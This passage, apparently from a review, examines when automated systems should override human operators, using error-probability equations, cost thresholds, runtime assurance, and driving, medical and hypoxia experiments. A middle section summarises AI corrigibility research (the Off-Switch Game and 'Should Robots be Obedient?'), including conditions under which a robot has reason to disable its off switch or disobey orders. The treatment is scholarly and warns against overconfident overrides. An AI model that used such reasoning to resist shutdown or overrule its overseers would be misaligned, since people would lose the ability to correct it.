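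The computer may also fail to detect that the driver is already braking, with probability P("U" | U) × P("NA" | A). This error should be rare, because a car can easily detect its own driver's braking. If it happened, the driver would only feel slightly stronger braking than expected. Braking hard in safe traffic is a worse error. When the driver is not braking, its probability is P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA).

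For an unsafe action, the lane change, the computer works in the opposite order. It first infers that the driver is about to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether a faster car is coming. If one is, the chances of preventing the accident are:

- Hard protection: P("A" | A) × P("U" | U)
- Soft protection: P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(driver gives up | soft protection)
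- Warning: P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(driver gives up | warning)

Suppose the computer detects 90 per cent of intended lane changes and recognizes 95 per cent of the dangerous situations. Suppose also that 80 per cent of drivers abandon the lane change when the wheel stiffens, and 60 per cent do so after a warning. On these invented figures, hard protection prevents about 86 per cent of the accidents, soft protection 68 per cent and a warning 51 per cent. Whatever the figures, hard protection never prevents fewer accidents than the other two, because it does not depend on the driver's cooperation.

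If the lane is clear, the computer intervenes wrongly with probability P("A" | A) × P("U" | S) under all three designs, but the error does the most harm under hard protection. The driver can still change lanes after a wrong warning or under soft protection. Hard protection prevents this, which could be serious if the driver was trying to avoid an obstacle ahead. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can easily make P("U" | S) small, since engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single alarm threshold suits drivers with different skills and views of risk.

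Another error does almost no harm. The computer may wrongly infer that a driver staying in lane wants to leave it, and block a lane change. The block has no effect until someone turns the wheel, so the driver may never find out unless the system sounds an alert.

All these products are valid only if the computer's two judgements fail independently, so that a computer that misreads the traffic is no more likely than usual to misread the driver. This is plausible in a car where different sensors monitor the road and the brake pedal, but much less plausible in the module. If the program infers that the crew member is impaired because the gas reading is high, one faulty sensor can make it both detect a leak that does not exist and ignore the person who denies it. If each error occurs 1 per cent of the time, both would occur together once in 10,000 times if they were independent, but once in 100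 if one fault caused both.

As far as prevention goes, the equations support letting the machine take authority. But Inagaki and Sheridan describe the costs of errors only in words, so the equations cannot tell a designer whether a particular override is worth its risks. (The drivers in the simulator studies they cite did not fully accept hard protection either, although it worked.)

### The cost threshold

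Putting a number on each kind of error closes that gap. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the machine has to go on, including what the operator says. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong override and *M* the cost of a missed one. An override does harm if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Leaving the operator in control does harm if the danger is real, so its expected cost is *pM*. Overriding is the less harmful choice when

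(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a missed override and a wrong one are equally bad, the machine should override when danger is more likely than not. If a missed override is 99 times as bad as a wrong one, the machine should override when the chance of danger is above 1 per cent.

*W* and *M* must count only the harm beyond what the right choice would have caused. A real leak may injure the crew member whether or not the hatch closes, so *M* is the harm that closing it would have prevented, minus any harm that closing it would have caused.

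Doctors use the same reasoning when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) also considered the option of testing first, and derived two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between, where the test is worth its risks.

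### The module case in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a leak is present in one in 1,000 of the program's air checks, that the sensor detects 99 per cent of leaks, and that it raises a false alarm in one in 1,000 checks of clean air. A million checks would then include 1,000 leaks, of which the sensor detects 990, and 999,000 checks of clean air, which produce 999 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a leak is therefore 990 / (990 + 999), or about 0.50. Although the sensor is very accurate, about half of its alarms are false because leaks are so rare.

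The crew member then orders the program to stop. How much her order should change the estimate depends on how often she objects to real leaks and how often to false alarms. Suppose a competent crew member, who can check a second instrument or look at the pipe, objects in 5 per cent of real leaks and 90 per cent of false alarms. She would object to about 50 of the 990 real alarms and about 899 of the 999 false ones. Her objection therefore lowers the probability of a leak to 50 / (50 + 899), or about 0.05.

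If she is too impaired to tell a leak from a false alarm, she is equally likely to object in either case, so her objection leaves the probability at 0.50.

Suppose closing the hatch on a healthy person does 50 units of harm and leaving it open during a real leak does 100. Closing it then does less expected harm when the probability of a real leak is above 50 / 150, or one third.

| What the crew member does | Probability of a leak | Less harmful choice |
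|---|---|---|
| Competent, objects | 0.05 | Leave the hatch open |
| Competent, does not object | 0.90 | Close it |
| Too impaired to tell, objects | 0.50 | Close it |

Whether overriding the crew member does less harm depends on whether she is impaired. If she is competent, obeying her has an expected harm of about 5, compared with 47 for overriding her. If she is impaired, the expected harm is about 50 for obeying her and about 25 for overriding her.

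The program may not know whether she is impaired, and a real leak could itself be clouding her judgement. Suppose she is always competent in clean air, but the gas impairs some of the people it reaches, and impaired people object 90 per cent of the time. If the gas impairs half of those exposed, her objection lowers the probability of a leak only to about 0.34, just over the threshold for an override. An override does less harm once that share exceeds about 48 per cent. The program should therefore obey her if the gas irritates the lungs but leaves the mind clear, though her calm refusal is poor evidence of clean air if the gas quickly causes confusion.

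The result also depends on the sensor's record. After last week's false reading, an engineer might put the rate of false alarms at five in 1,000 instead of one. The probability of a leak after an alarm then drops to about 0.17, before taking any objection into account. If an impaired crew member objects, closing the hatch is no longer justified.

A second sensor with the same error rates as the first would help much more than any argument about the operator's state of mind. If it also raised an alarm, the probability of a leak would be about 0.98, even if a competent operator objected. That figure again assumes that the errors are independent. Two sensors from the same batch that draw air through the same contaminated filter may provide little more evidence than one.

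Checking the second sensor takes time, and the medical idea of a testing range can be used to work out how much delay is acceptable. When a crew member is impaired, acting at once has an expected harm of about 25, while acting on the second sensor's reading has an expected harm of about 0.5, plus any harm from the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay does more than about 24 units of harm, roughly a quarter of the harm from leaving the hatch open throughout a leak.

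These numbers also show why asking whether the person or the machine is the better judge can mislead. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gave a criterion for assigning failure detection to one or the other, based on the misses and false alarms of both, the benefits and harms of their decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. In the module, the sensor misses 1 per cent of leaks, whereas the competent crew member would wrongly dismiss 5 per cent. The sensor also raises far fewer false alarms than she would if she wrongly reported a leak in 10 per cent of checks without one. A designer who had to choose one of them would choose the sensor. Yet a program that closes the hatch on every alarm causes about 51,000 units of harm over a million checks, while one that gives way to competent objections causes about 11,000, because the crew member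 makes different mistakes from the sensor.

### The landing case in numbers

In another invented example with the same probabilities, the pilot's warning of low cabin pressure is right half the time, and a competent refusal lowers the probability of danger to 0.05. An unwanted landing at another airport does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a pilot who is short of oxygen in control does 100. The threshold for overriding him is 1 / 101, or about 0.01. Since 0.05 is well above that, a system that followed the formula would override even a competent pilot.

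The two cases differ only in *W*. With these probabilities and *M* at 100, the system should override every pilot if *W* is below about 5.5, only impaired pilots if *W* is between about 5.5 and 99, and no pilot if *W* is above about 99. *W* is 50 for a closed hatch, so the decision depends on the pilot's competence. For a safe landing *W* is 1, so the system should override the pilot whether competent or impaired.

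Setting *W* to 1 is only right if the automatic landing is very safe. If 100 stands for losing the aircraft and everyone in it, a 1 in 18 chance that a needless landing would kill everyone would be enough to make the system obey a competent pilot. No one would certify a system that dangerous for routine use, but an emergency landing in fog on a short, icy runway could be much riskier than one in good weather. *W* should therefore vary with the weather, the airport and the condition of the aircraft.

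### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for the dignity of a competent operator. Raising *W* would only partly fix this, because *W* counts only when there was no danger. The harm *D* of overruling a competent person would count whether or not there was danger, so the test becomes *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W* + *D*. With the landing figures, the system should obey the competent pilot if *D* is more than about 4.3. Anyone who thinks a competent adult flying alone has an absolute right to refuse will reject any value of *D*, since a large enough danger would always outweigh it.

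The formula also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. In the module, nearly all the harm from a wrong closure falls on the crew member, while much of the harm from a missed one falls on her colleagues. If the gas threatened only her but the total harms were the same, the formula would give the same answer. The ethical difference between protecting others and protecting someone against her will has to be reflected in the values assigned to the harms, or in a separate limit on what the program may do.

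The calculation compares only two options at a time, but a designer can apply it to each step of a shutdown separately. Suppose that needlessly stopping the ventilation does 2 units of harm, and failing to stop it during a leak still does 100. The program should then stop the ventilation if the probability of a leak is above about 0.02. When a competent crew member objects, that probability is 0.05, so the program should stop the ventilation but leave the hatch open. This agrees with the ethical case for trying gentler measures first.

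The larger difficulty is estimating the inputs to the calculation. Engineers can measure a sensor's false-alarm rate on a test bench, but hardly anyone has counted how often competent crew members wrongly dismiss real leaks, because leaks are too rare. For an unforeseen emergency, there may be no useful error rate. In the module example, raising one false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000 reverses the answer, so a designer should test a range of plausible figures and distrust any policy that works for only a few of them.

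### Waiting until the last safe moment

Runtime assurance avoids estimating the operator's state of mind. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain how it works in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller, which can be a person or a complex program, issues a command, and a monitor checks the command and the state of the vehicle. Safe commands go through unchanged. If a command would make the vehicle unsafe, it is replaced by one from a simple backup controller whose behaviour engineers have verified in advance. The Simplex architecture simply switches between the two controllers. Another version substitutes the safe command closest to the original, which makes the intervention smoother.

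A crash can become unavoidable before it happens, so the monitor must check whether the vehicle can still avoid one. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the strongest possible braking, the car can stop in time only when *v*² ≤ 2*bd*. With brakes that reduce the speed by 8 metres per second every second, a car 16 metres from the wall can be going at most 16 metres per second. At 17, it will hit the wall even under full braking. The monitor must start braking when *v*² reaches 2*bd*, or slightly earlier to allow for delays.

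For more complicated vehicles, engineers often cannot write the boundary as a formula. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state many times a second and check that it ends in a state the vehicle can safely maintain. This can be a standstill for a car, a circle clear of terrain for an aeroplane, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

The threshold helps explain why the machine should wait before overriding. While recovery is still possible, leaving the operator in control for another second adds almost no harm, because the machine can still intervene a second later. *M* for that second is close to zero, and the threshold is close to one. At the last recoverable moment, *M* jumps to the full harm of the accident. The operator has also had every chance to act by then, and a competent one usually would have, so continued inaction is evidence that something is wrong.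 The automatic ground-avoidance system on US fighters is the best-known example of an override that waits until the last recoverable moment.

The monitor treats the primary controller as a black box. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper about a safety filter on an F-16 test jet, notes that the same principle can be used to supervise human pilots and complex flight controllers whose safety is difficult to verify. If the aircraft is about to hit a mountain, the monitor responds the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or suicidal. It therefore doesn't need to test the pilot's capacity, but it also doesn't take into account any good reason for the pilot's command.

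Runtime assurance suits dangers with well-understood physics. Its guarantees hold for a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that they become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. A gas leak has no clear boundary between safe and unsafe. The crew member's exposure builds up gradually, the gas may spread unevenly, and the sensor needed to identify the last safe moment is the one in dispute. Closing the hatch is also a safe backup only for the people outside. Hobbs and colleagues use the term innocuity for the requirement that a safety action not do unacceptable harm elsewhere in the system. A closure that traps someone would fail this requirement unless the designers had decided to accept that harm.

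The pilot's decision to fly on is a different problem because the aircraft can be stable while its pilot loses the ability to land it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on runtime assurance focused on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions. Its own monitor checks whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to complete the mission, stay out of restricted areas and remain within its budget. That research concerns self-driving cars, but a similar monitor on an aircraft could check whether the pilot's chosen route leaves a reachable airport and enough fuel. It would also need to account for low oxygen, which harms the people on board long before the fuel runs out.

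Designers must also decide when the operator gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the vehicle is inside the safe region, even if the pilot is unconscious, and this might make control switch rapidly back and forth. A latched system keeps control until it meets a separate release condition, such as reaching a certain state or having a person confirm that the problem is over. For the pilot, a sensible condition might be answering correctly after several minutes in thicker air.

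Even when a monitor's physics is sound, its designer has to balance missed interventions against needless ones. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft with lifts, where failing to detect a person between closing doors is far worse than stopping the doors when nobody is there, partly because people can nearly always take the stairs. On a military aircraft, a needless intervention interrupts the mission, and one pilot in the research they cite thought that a single needless intervention would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A wrong override can therefore lead to missed overrides later, and the simple threshold ignores that harm unless the designer adds it to *W*.

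### Deferring to a person who may be wrong

Some formal models instead examine when a well-designed machine would choose to defer. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives the human the higher authority from the outset. Control passes from the human to the machine only if both agree. When the machine has control, the human can override it, with a probability that reflects how inclined that person is to intervene. In the range where the human acts without the machine's agreement, taking over is worthwhile if human control would save at least the switching cost divided by that probability. If switching costs 10, the saving must be at least about 11 for an operator with a 90 per cent chance of intervening, and at least 20 for one with a 50 per cent chance.

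In a task of holding a small drone at the right altitude, switching control by these rules had a lower cost than leaving either party in control throughout. But the model assumes that the human and the machine are minimizing the same cost function and carry out the best joint plan, so it does not cover an impaired pilot who refuses a handover that would save his life. Banik and Hovakimyan also leave matching their measure of intervention to real operators for future work.

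*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can bypass a human but might have reasons not to. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human. It is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value to the human, *U*. It can act without asking, propose the action and let the human block it, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative.

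Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human. If it thinks *U* could be positive or negative, it strictly gains by deferring, because the human blocks exactly the actions that would do harm. The gain over the robot's next best option equals the expected benefit from the good cases or the expected harm from the bad ones, whichever is smaller.

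In the module example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a leak, and closing the hatch is worth 100 if the leak is real and −50 if it isn't. Closing without asking has an expected value of 50 − 25 = 25. Deferring to someone who always knows whether there is a leak is worth 50. Deferring to the competent crew member, who wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good closures and wrongly allows 10 per cent of bad ones, is worth 45. The impaired crew member allows 10 per cent of closures whether or not there is a leak, so deferring to her is worth only 2.5. The program should therefore defer to the competent crew member and override the impaired one, which is also what the threshold calculation implied.

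If the program is certain that the leak is real, deferring even to the competent crew member looks like a mistake, because closing is worth 100 and asking her is worth 95. This matches another result in the paper, that a robot that is sure of *U* has a reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. A machine that is overconfident in its own estimate will therefore override good operators even while trying to help them.

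For an estimate of *U* that follows a normal distribution, the paper gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of *U* and σ² its variance. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its true value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain about *U*, if the human's choices track *U*. It has less reason to defer when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad and the human is likely to contradict that expectation. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can estimate well what it should do and the toddler has very little idea.

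In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it defer to the human more but produce less value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot fix overconfidence simply by making the machine more uncertain about everything.

The game has severe limits as a model of emergencies. It has one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about *U*. The paper acknowledges that if other sources exist, a robot may have a reason to disable the switch, consult them and then decide. The game also assumes that people are most likely to err when little is at stake, but a pilot short of oxygen can make his worst mistake when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the original assumptions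 about how people err and how the robot's beliefs vary, calling them typically unrealistic, and found that the choice in general depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tested several models of imperfect rationality and reached a conclusion similar to the original paper's, that unless the robot is uncertain, it will not defer to an imperfect human.

The original game also assumes that a rational human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) let the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, and found that the machine may then have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. This version is closer to the module, where a healthy, sensible crew member may order the hatch to stay open because she cannot smell an odourless gas that the sensor has detected. A machine can always defer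 to a rational person who is fully informed, and need never defer if it is fully informed itself, but neither condition holds in a real emergency. The paper also warns that simple attempts to encourage deference under partial information may backfire.

### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives many orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. The robot estimates the person's preferences from past orders and does what that estimate favours. The paper measures the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the extra value it produces compared with always obeying.

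The best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it does better by disobeying some orders whenever the person isn't perfectly rational. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

All this assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the person. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. When the model instead included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it did with the true model, and still did better than if it had always obeyed. They concluded that designers should eventually aim for machines that decide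 intelligently when to obey, but that machines should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

A missing feature could easily matter in the module. Suppose the crew member wants the hatch open because an injured colleague is about to come through it. If the hatch program represents only gas levels and hatch positions, it can't represent her reason, and her order will look like a mistake.

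Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and calculates what it would have done if each order were the only one it had seen. They show that a robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood will follow a person's first order whenever some set of preferences within its model would make that order the best choice. If the robot would often have refused these orders, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. Designers could run a similar test in drills. If the hatch program often disagrees with healthy crews who have good reasons, it should not have the power to overrule them in a real leak.

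An emergency override would have far less to learn from than the robot in these simulations, which received a long series of unrelated orders from someone whose rationality stayed the same. The maximum-likelihood robot would take the same actions even if its designers had misjudged how rational that person was. But the proof assumes that rationality is constant, and the pilot becomes less rational as the cabin loses pressure. The system could learn a lot about what he values from hundreds of sensible commands on earlier flights and still put too much confidence in his latest refusal.

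## Experiments on overrides and impaired judgement

The calculations above depend on how often people obey a warning, how they react when a machine blocks them, and how badly low oxygen or stale air affects their decisions. Experiments have measured some of this, mostly with small groups in simulators and test chambers.

### Braking for drivers and blocking them

In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) had ten students who drove regularly drive on a simulated expressway in a moving simulator. The students had to hold about 80 kilometres an hour and normally stay in the left lane. To make them worse at anticipating the traffic, a recorded voice asked them to do a simple sum every three seconds. A display showed lane closures 450 metres ahead.

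In one scenario the student's own lane closed, and a faster car was approaching in the blind spot of the lane they had to enter. In the other the overtaking lane closed, and a fast car cut in front of the student and braked sharply. Each student drove both scenarios under three conditions: no help, a spoken warning, and automatic action. The automatic action was emergency braking when the car cut in and hard protection during the lane change, in which the computer cancelled the driver's steering and kept the car in its lane. Each scenario had two dangerous encounters, which gives 20 per condition.

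| Support | Collisions when changing lanes | Collisions when a car cut in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Spoken warning | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Automatic action | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the lane change, both kinds of support prevented most collisions. The students rated them as about equally effective but accepted the warning more readily than the block. When a car cut in, only automatic braking was significantly better than no help, and the students accepted it as readily as they accepted the warning. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was the better design for the lane change and automatic braking for the car that cut in.

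The lane-change result does not fit the equations in the previous section, which imply that hard protection always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. The difference of three collisions against one is too small to refute them, but they assume that the machine carries out its block perfectly, which it may not. Everyone also drove without support first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice, since a student who has been hit once from the blind spot will probably check it next time.

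Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared the same three conditions in a simulator. Both kinds of support prevented accidents, and acceptance again depended on the situation. Participants accepted a machine that acted on its own as long as it could not cause an automation surprise, an action that the operator did not expect and cannot explain.

The next experiment, reported in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008), replaced hard protection with soft protection and tested drivers who were short of time or information. Warnings and soft protection both helped, but warnings sometimes failed to keep the driver safe, and drivers who reasoned wrongly could make soft protection less effective. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) points out that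 a driver can disregard a warning after interpreting it reasonably but wrongly. For example, a driver who has just watched a fast car go past might think the warning was about that car and pull out in front of the next one.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured from this work that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, and may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The 2007 result suggests another explanation, that the drivers disliked being surprised. If surprise is the problem, the car could announce the block as it applies it, which is level 6.5 on the scale of automation. If the problem is being blocked at all, an announcement will not help much, and designers would have to choose between soft protection and an unpopular system. Comparing announced and unannounced blocks of the same lane change could help separate the two explanations.

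The drivers were reluctant to be blocked even by a computer that never made a mistake. They would presumably be more reluctant if it sometimes blocked a safe lane change, but the studies cannot show how much more.

These experiments also tested people who had missed something, which is easier to correct than a considered refusal. The crew member and the pilot have both heard the system's reasons and rejected them, whereas a student who steers towards an unseen car has not. The soft-protection study comes closest to their situation, because its drivers could insist by pushing through a stiffened wheel, and it found that they sometimes did so for bad reasons.

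### After the machine misses a danger

Drivers also adapt to a machine that is usually right. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, gave 20 students 17 short drives in a fixed simulator with adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a set distance. The system could handle gentle but not hard braking by that car. In the first three drives, the students had to notice hard braking without an alert. In the next seven, they always received a timely alert to brake. In the eleventh drive, the alert failed.

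| Drive | Average time before braking |
|---|---|
| 3, no alert system | 1.62 seconds |
| 10, correct alert | 1.29 seconds |
| 11, alert missing | 2.63 seconds |

Compared with their drives before they had an alert, the students braked a third of a second sooner when the alert worked and a second later when it failed. At 36 kilometres an hour, the car would travel about 13 metres further before braking in drive 11 than in drive 10.

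For half the students, the alert failed again in the twelfth drive. This time they braked after 1.73 seconds on average, close to their time without the system, because the first failure had made them watch the road. Before that failure, 15 of 27 recorded comments described relying on the alert to assess the situation, compared with 6 of 28 afterwards. But trust ratings recovered quickly once correct alerts resumed, so Inagaki and colleagues warned against assuming that a driver who has experienced one failure will stay vigilant. They saw this as a reason to have a technical backup.

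All of this happened within 17 drives of about three minutes each, so it cannot show how drivers behave after years of correct alerts. It does suggest that P(driver brakes | warning), which is fixed in the equations, depends on what the machine has done recently. The crew member who doubts her sensor after last week's false reading is making a similar adjustment, though in response to a false alarm rather than a missed one like the students experienced.

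The same paper sets out designs for the backup. One only warns, another warns and then brakes if the driver has not done so within two seconds, and another brakes at the same moment as it warns. The measured times suggest that the two-second wait would usually leave an attentive driver in control, since students with a correct alert braked after 1.29 seconds on average. Inagaki and colleagues also built a computer model of drivers, which assumes that someone with complete faith in the system takes around three seconds to respond. With the two-second wait, the car would brake before that driver did. The experiment did not measure the three-second response time.

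### Who decides when a fault leaves little time

Process control is closer to the module case because its usual automatic response is to shut something down. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), in *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks*, had people run a simulated plant while an automated system diagnosed faults. The experimenters varied how reliable the diagnosis was, how quickly faults developed, and whether the operator managed the faults manually or the automation could take over. They counted accidents and unnecessary shutdowns, and asked operators about their trust in the system and their self-confidence.

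Operators trusted the automation less when it became less reliable, but their self-confidence hardly depended on its reliability. They had difficulty controlling the process only while they were also managing a fault, and they could prevent unnecessary shutdowns. Moray and colleagues still concluded that the automation must have final authority when time is critical. These findings are compatible, because an operator who can tell a false alarm from a real fault can help only if there is time to check before a pipe bursts. The operators sat safely outside the plant, so the study doesn't show how people behave when a shutdown would trap them.

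In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) collected trust ratings for systems that can change their own level of automation and take authority in an emergency. They noted that people might not accept such systems even where safety requires them.

Inagaki worked out the timing question most fully for aircraft take-offs. If an engine fails while the aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot should stop if the speed is below a threshold called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). Other events, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, can feel much like an engine failure.

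His model compares the expected losses after an alert, given that the alert may be false and that the pilot may misunderstand it or hesitate. It gives a different answer at different speeds:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate.
- In between, the choice depends on the situation.

A 2000 paper by Inagaki presents the result as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof is about a model, and its value depends on the model's assumptions about errors and costs.

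An alternative to overriding the pilot is to help him decide faster. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies during the emergency. Inagaki proposed that the display should read "Abort" or "Go" instead. In experiments in 1999, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer. This suggests that good information does not always make an override unnecessary, at least when the pilot has about a second to use it. The pilot in the landing case has minutes, and the reason to doubt his judgement is his oxygen supply, so the take-off experiments don't show whether the system should override him.

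The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed on who should start the transfer of control. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) had people do several tasks at once and found that they managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to hand over a tracking task. Harris and colleagues (1994) found that leaving this choice to people may be less beneficial when the workload changes abruptly or unexpectedly. An experiment a year earlier found that tired participants were less likely to turn the automation on even when they were supposed to. This is a problem for any design that waits for a failing operator to ask for help. However, these were laboratory tasks, and forgetting to hand over a tracking task is a much less serious failure than refusing to descend.

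Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. This supports the latched systems described earlier.

Computer simulations have filled some of the gaps in this research. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, where the operator can veto an action within a limited time, finished the procedure fastest. Level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, did best on mental workload, so the preferred level can depend on the measure chosen. The operators were also simulated, so the study does not show what real operators would do with a veto. O’Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed adaptive automation for the US nuclear regulator and still found only limited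 research.

### A hard stop in two hospitals

Hardly any experiments have tested a block on trained professionals doing their real jobs. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports one in medicine. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. At two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a prescribing system that blocked orders for the two drugs together or to the hospitals' existing practice. The block was only a "nearly" hard stop because the design left a way around it.

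The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The hard stop worked very well by this measure. Clinicians gave the desirable response to 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent) in the group with the hard stop, and in 20 of 148 corresponding cases (14 per cent) in the comparison group.

The trial nevertheless ended early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it promptly, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. For these patients, the combination the computer blocked was apparently the right choice, or at least better than waiting.

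In the trial, wrong overrides delayed treatment for roughly one patient in every 49 alerts. The trial did not measure how many serious bleeds the hard stop prevented, so it cannot show whether the hard stop did more good than harm. Stopping the trial was still reasonable, because the delays harmed identifiable patients and there were other ways to prevent the interaction.

The trial is good evidence about refusals by competent people. The clinicians were qualified, they had information about their patients that the software lacked, and nobody had reason to think their judgement was impaired. They were like a healthy crew member who asks for the hatch to stay open. But when the computer blocks a doctor's order, the doctor can telephone a pharmacist, and the patient can often wait an hour. Designers of a hatch program have to provide an equally usable way to appeal, or accept longer delays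 and greater harm.

### Low oxygen

The landing case depends on what low oxygen does to a person's mind. The usual measure is the time of useful consciousness, the time between losing an adequate oxygen supply and losing the ability to take sensible corrective action. A person may remain awake well after it ends. The US Federal Aviation Administration publishes approximate times for training pilots:

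| Altitude | Time of useful consciousness |
|---|---|
| 18,000 feet | 20 to 30 minutes |
| 22,000 feet | 10 minutes |
| 25,000 feet | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 30,000 feet | 1 to 2 minutes |
| 35,000 feet | 30 to 60 seconds |
| 40,000 feet | 15 to 20 seconds |

A rapid loss of pressure can cut these times by about half. The times depend on the altitude equivalent to the air pressure in the cabin, which can be lower than the aircraft's actual altitude. An aircraft at 30,000 feet with a slow leak may have a cabin at 15,000 feet for some time, so its pilot will deteriorate gradually, as probably happened to the crew of the Helios airliner that crashed in Greece in 2005.

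These figures leave a designer little margin. The Cirrus system described earlier begins its descent three minutes after its first alertness check. At 25,000 feet, the pilot may lose the ability to act at about that point. At 35,000 feet, three minutes would be far too late for the pilot to take part in the decision, though the descent might still save everyone on board.

The times come from altitude-chamber volunteers, who are usually healthy and rested, know what is about to happen, and have an instructor and a mask within reach. A pilot who is busy, tired or unaware of the leak may do worse, and individuals differ widely. A system that measures only cabin pressure can therefore estimate roughly how long an average person has left, but it cannot determine whether a particular pilot's refusal is sound.

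Judgement can also suffer before the end of the process, which is the stage the table describes. Nesthus, Rush and Wreggit (1997), in *Effects of Mild Hypoxia on Pilot Performances at General Aviation Altitudes*, compared ten pilots who breathed thinned air with ten who breathed ordinary air during simulated cross-country flights. The simulated altitudes went no higher than 12,500 feet, where US rules allow private pilots to fly without extra oxygen. The pilots with less oxygen made more procedural errors in some parts of the flights at 10,000 feet and above. Groups of this size can show that mild hypoxia affects performance, but they can hardly be used to predict which pilot will make which mistake.

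Deciding whether to continue a flight is a separate matter from following procedures correctly. *Decision making under hypoxia* (Pighin et al., 2012) reported that people short of oxygen took more risks when choosing between losses, but not when choosing between gains. Diverting may look to the pilot like a certain loss of a few hours and some money, while flying on is a gamble that might avoid any loss. If the laboratory finding carries over, low oxygen would push him towards flying on, which is the choice he makes. That is very uncertain, since choosing between sums of money on a questionnaire is very different from making decisions in a cockpit, and plenty of pilots with normal oxygen levels also dislike diverting.

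### Carbon dioxide

A spacecraft crew is more likely to face excess carbon dioxide, which builds up wherever people breathe in a closed space. Outdoor air contains a little over 400 parts per million, and stuffy meeting rooms often exceed 1,000. Two experiments with the same number of people and the same main test gave conflicting results on how such levels affect decision making.

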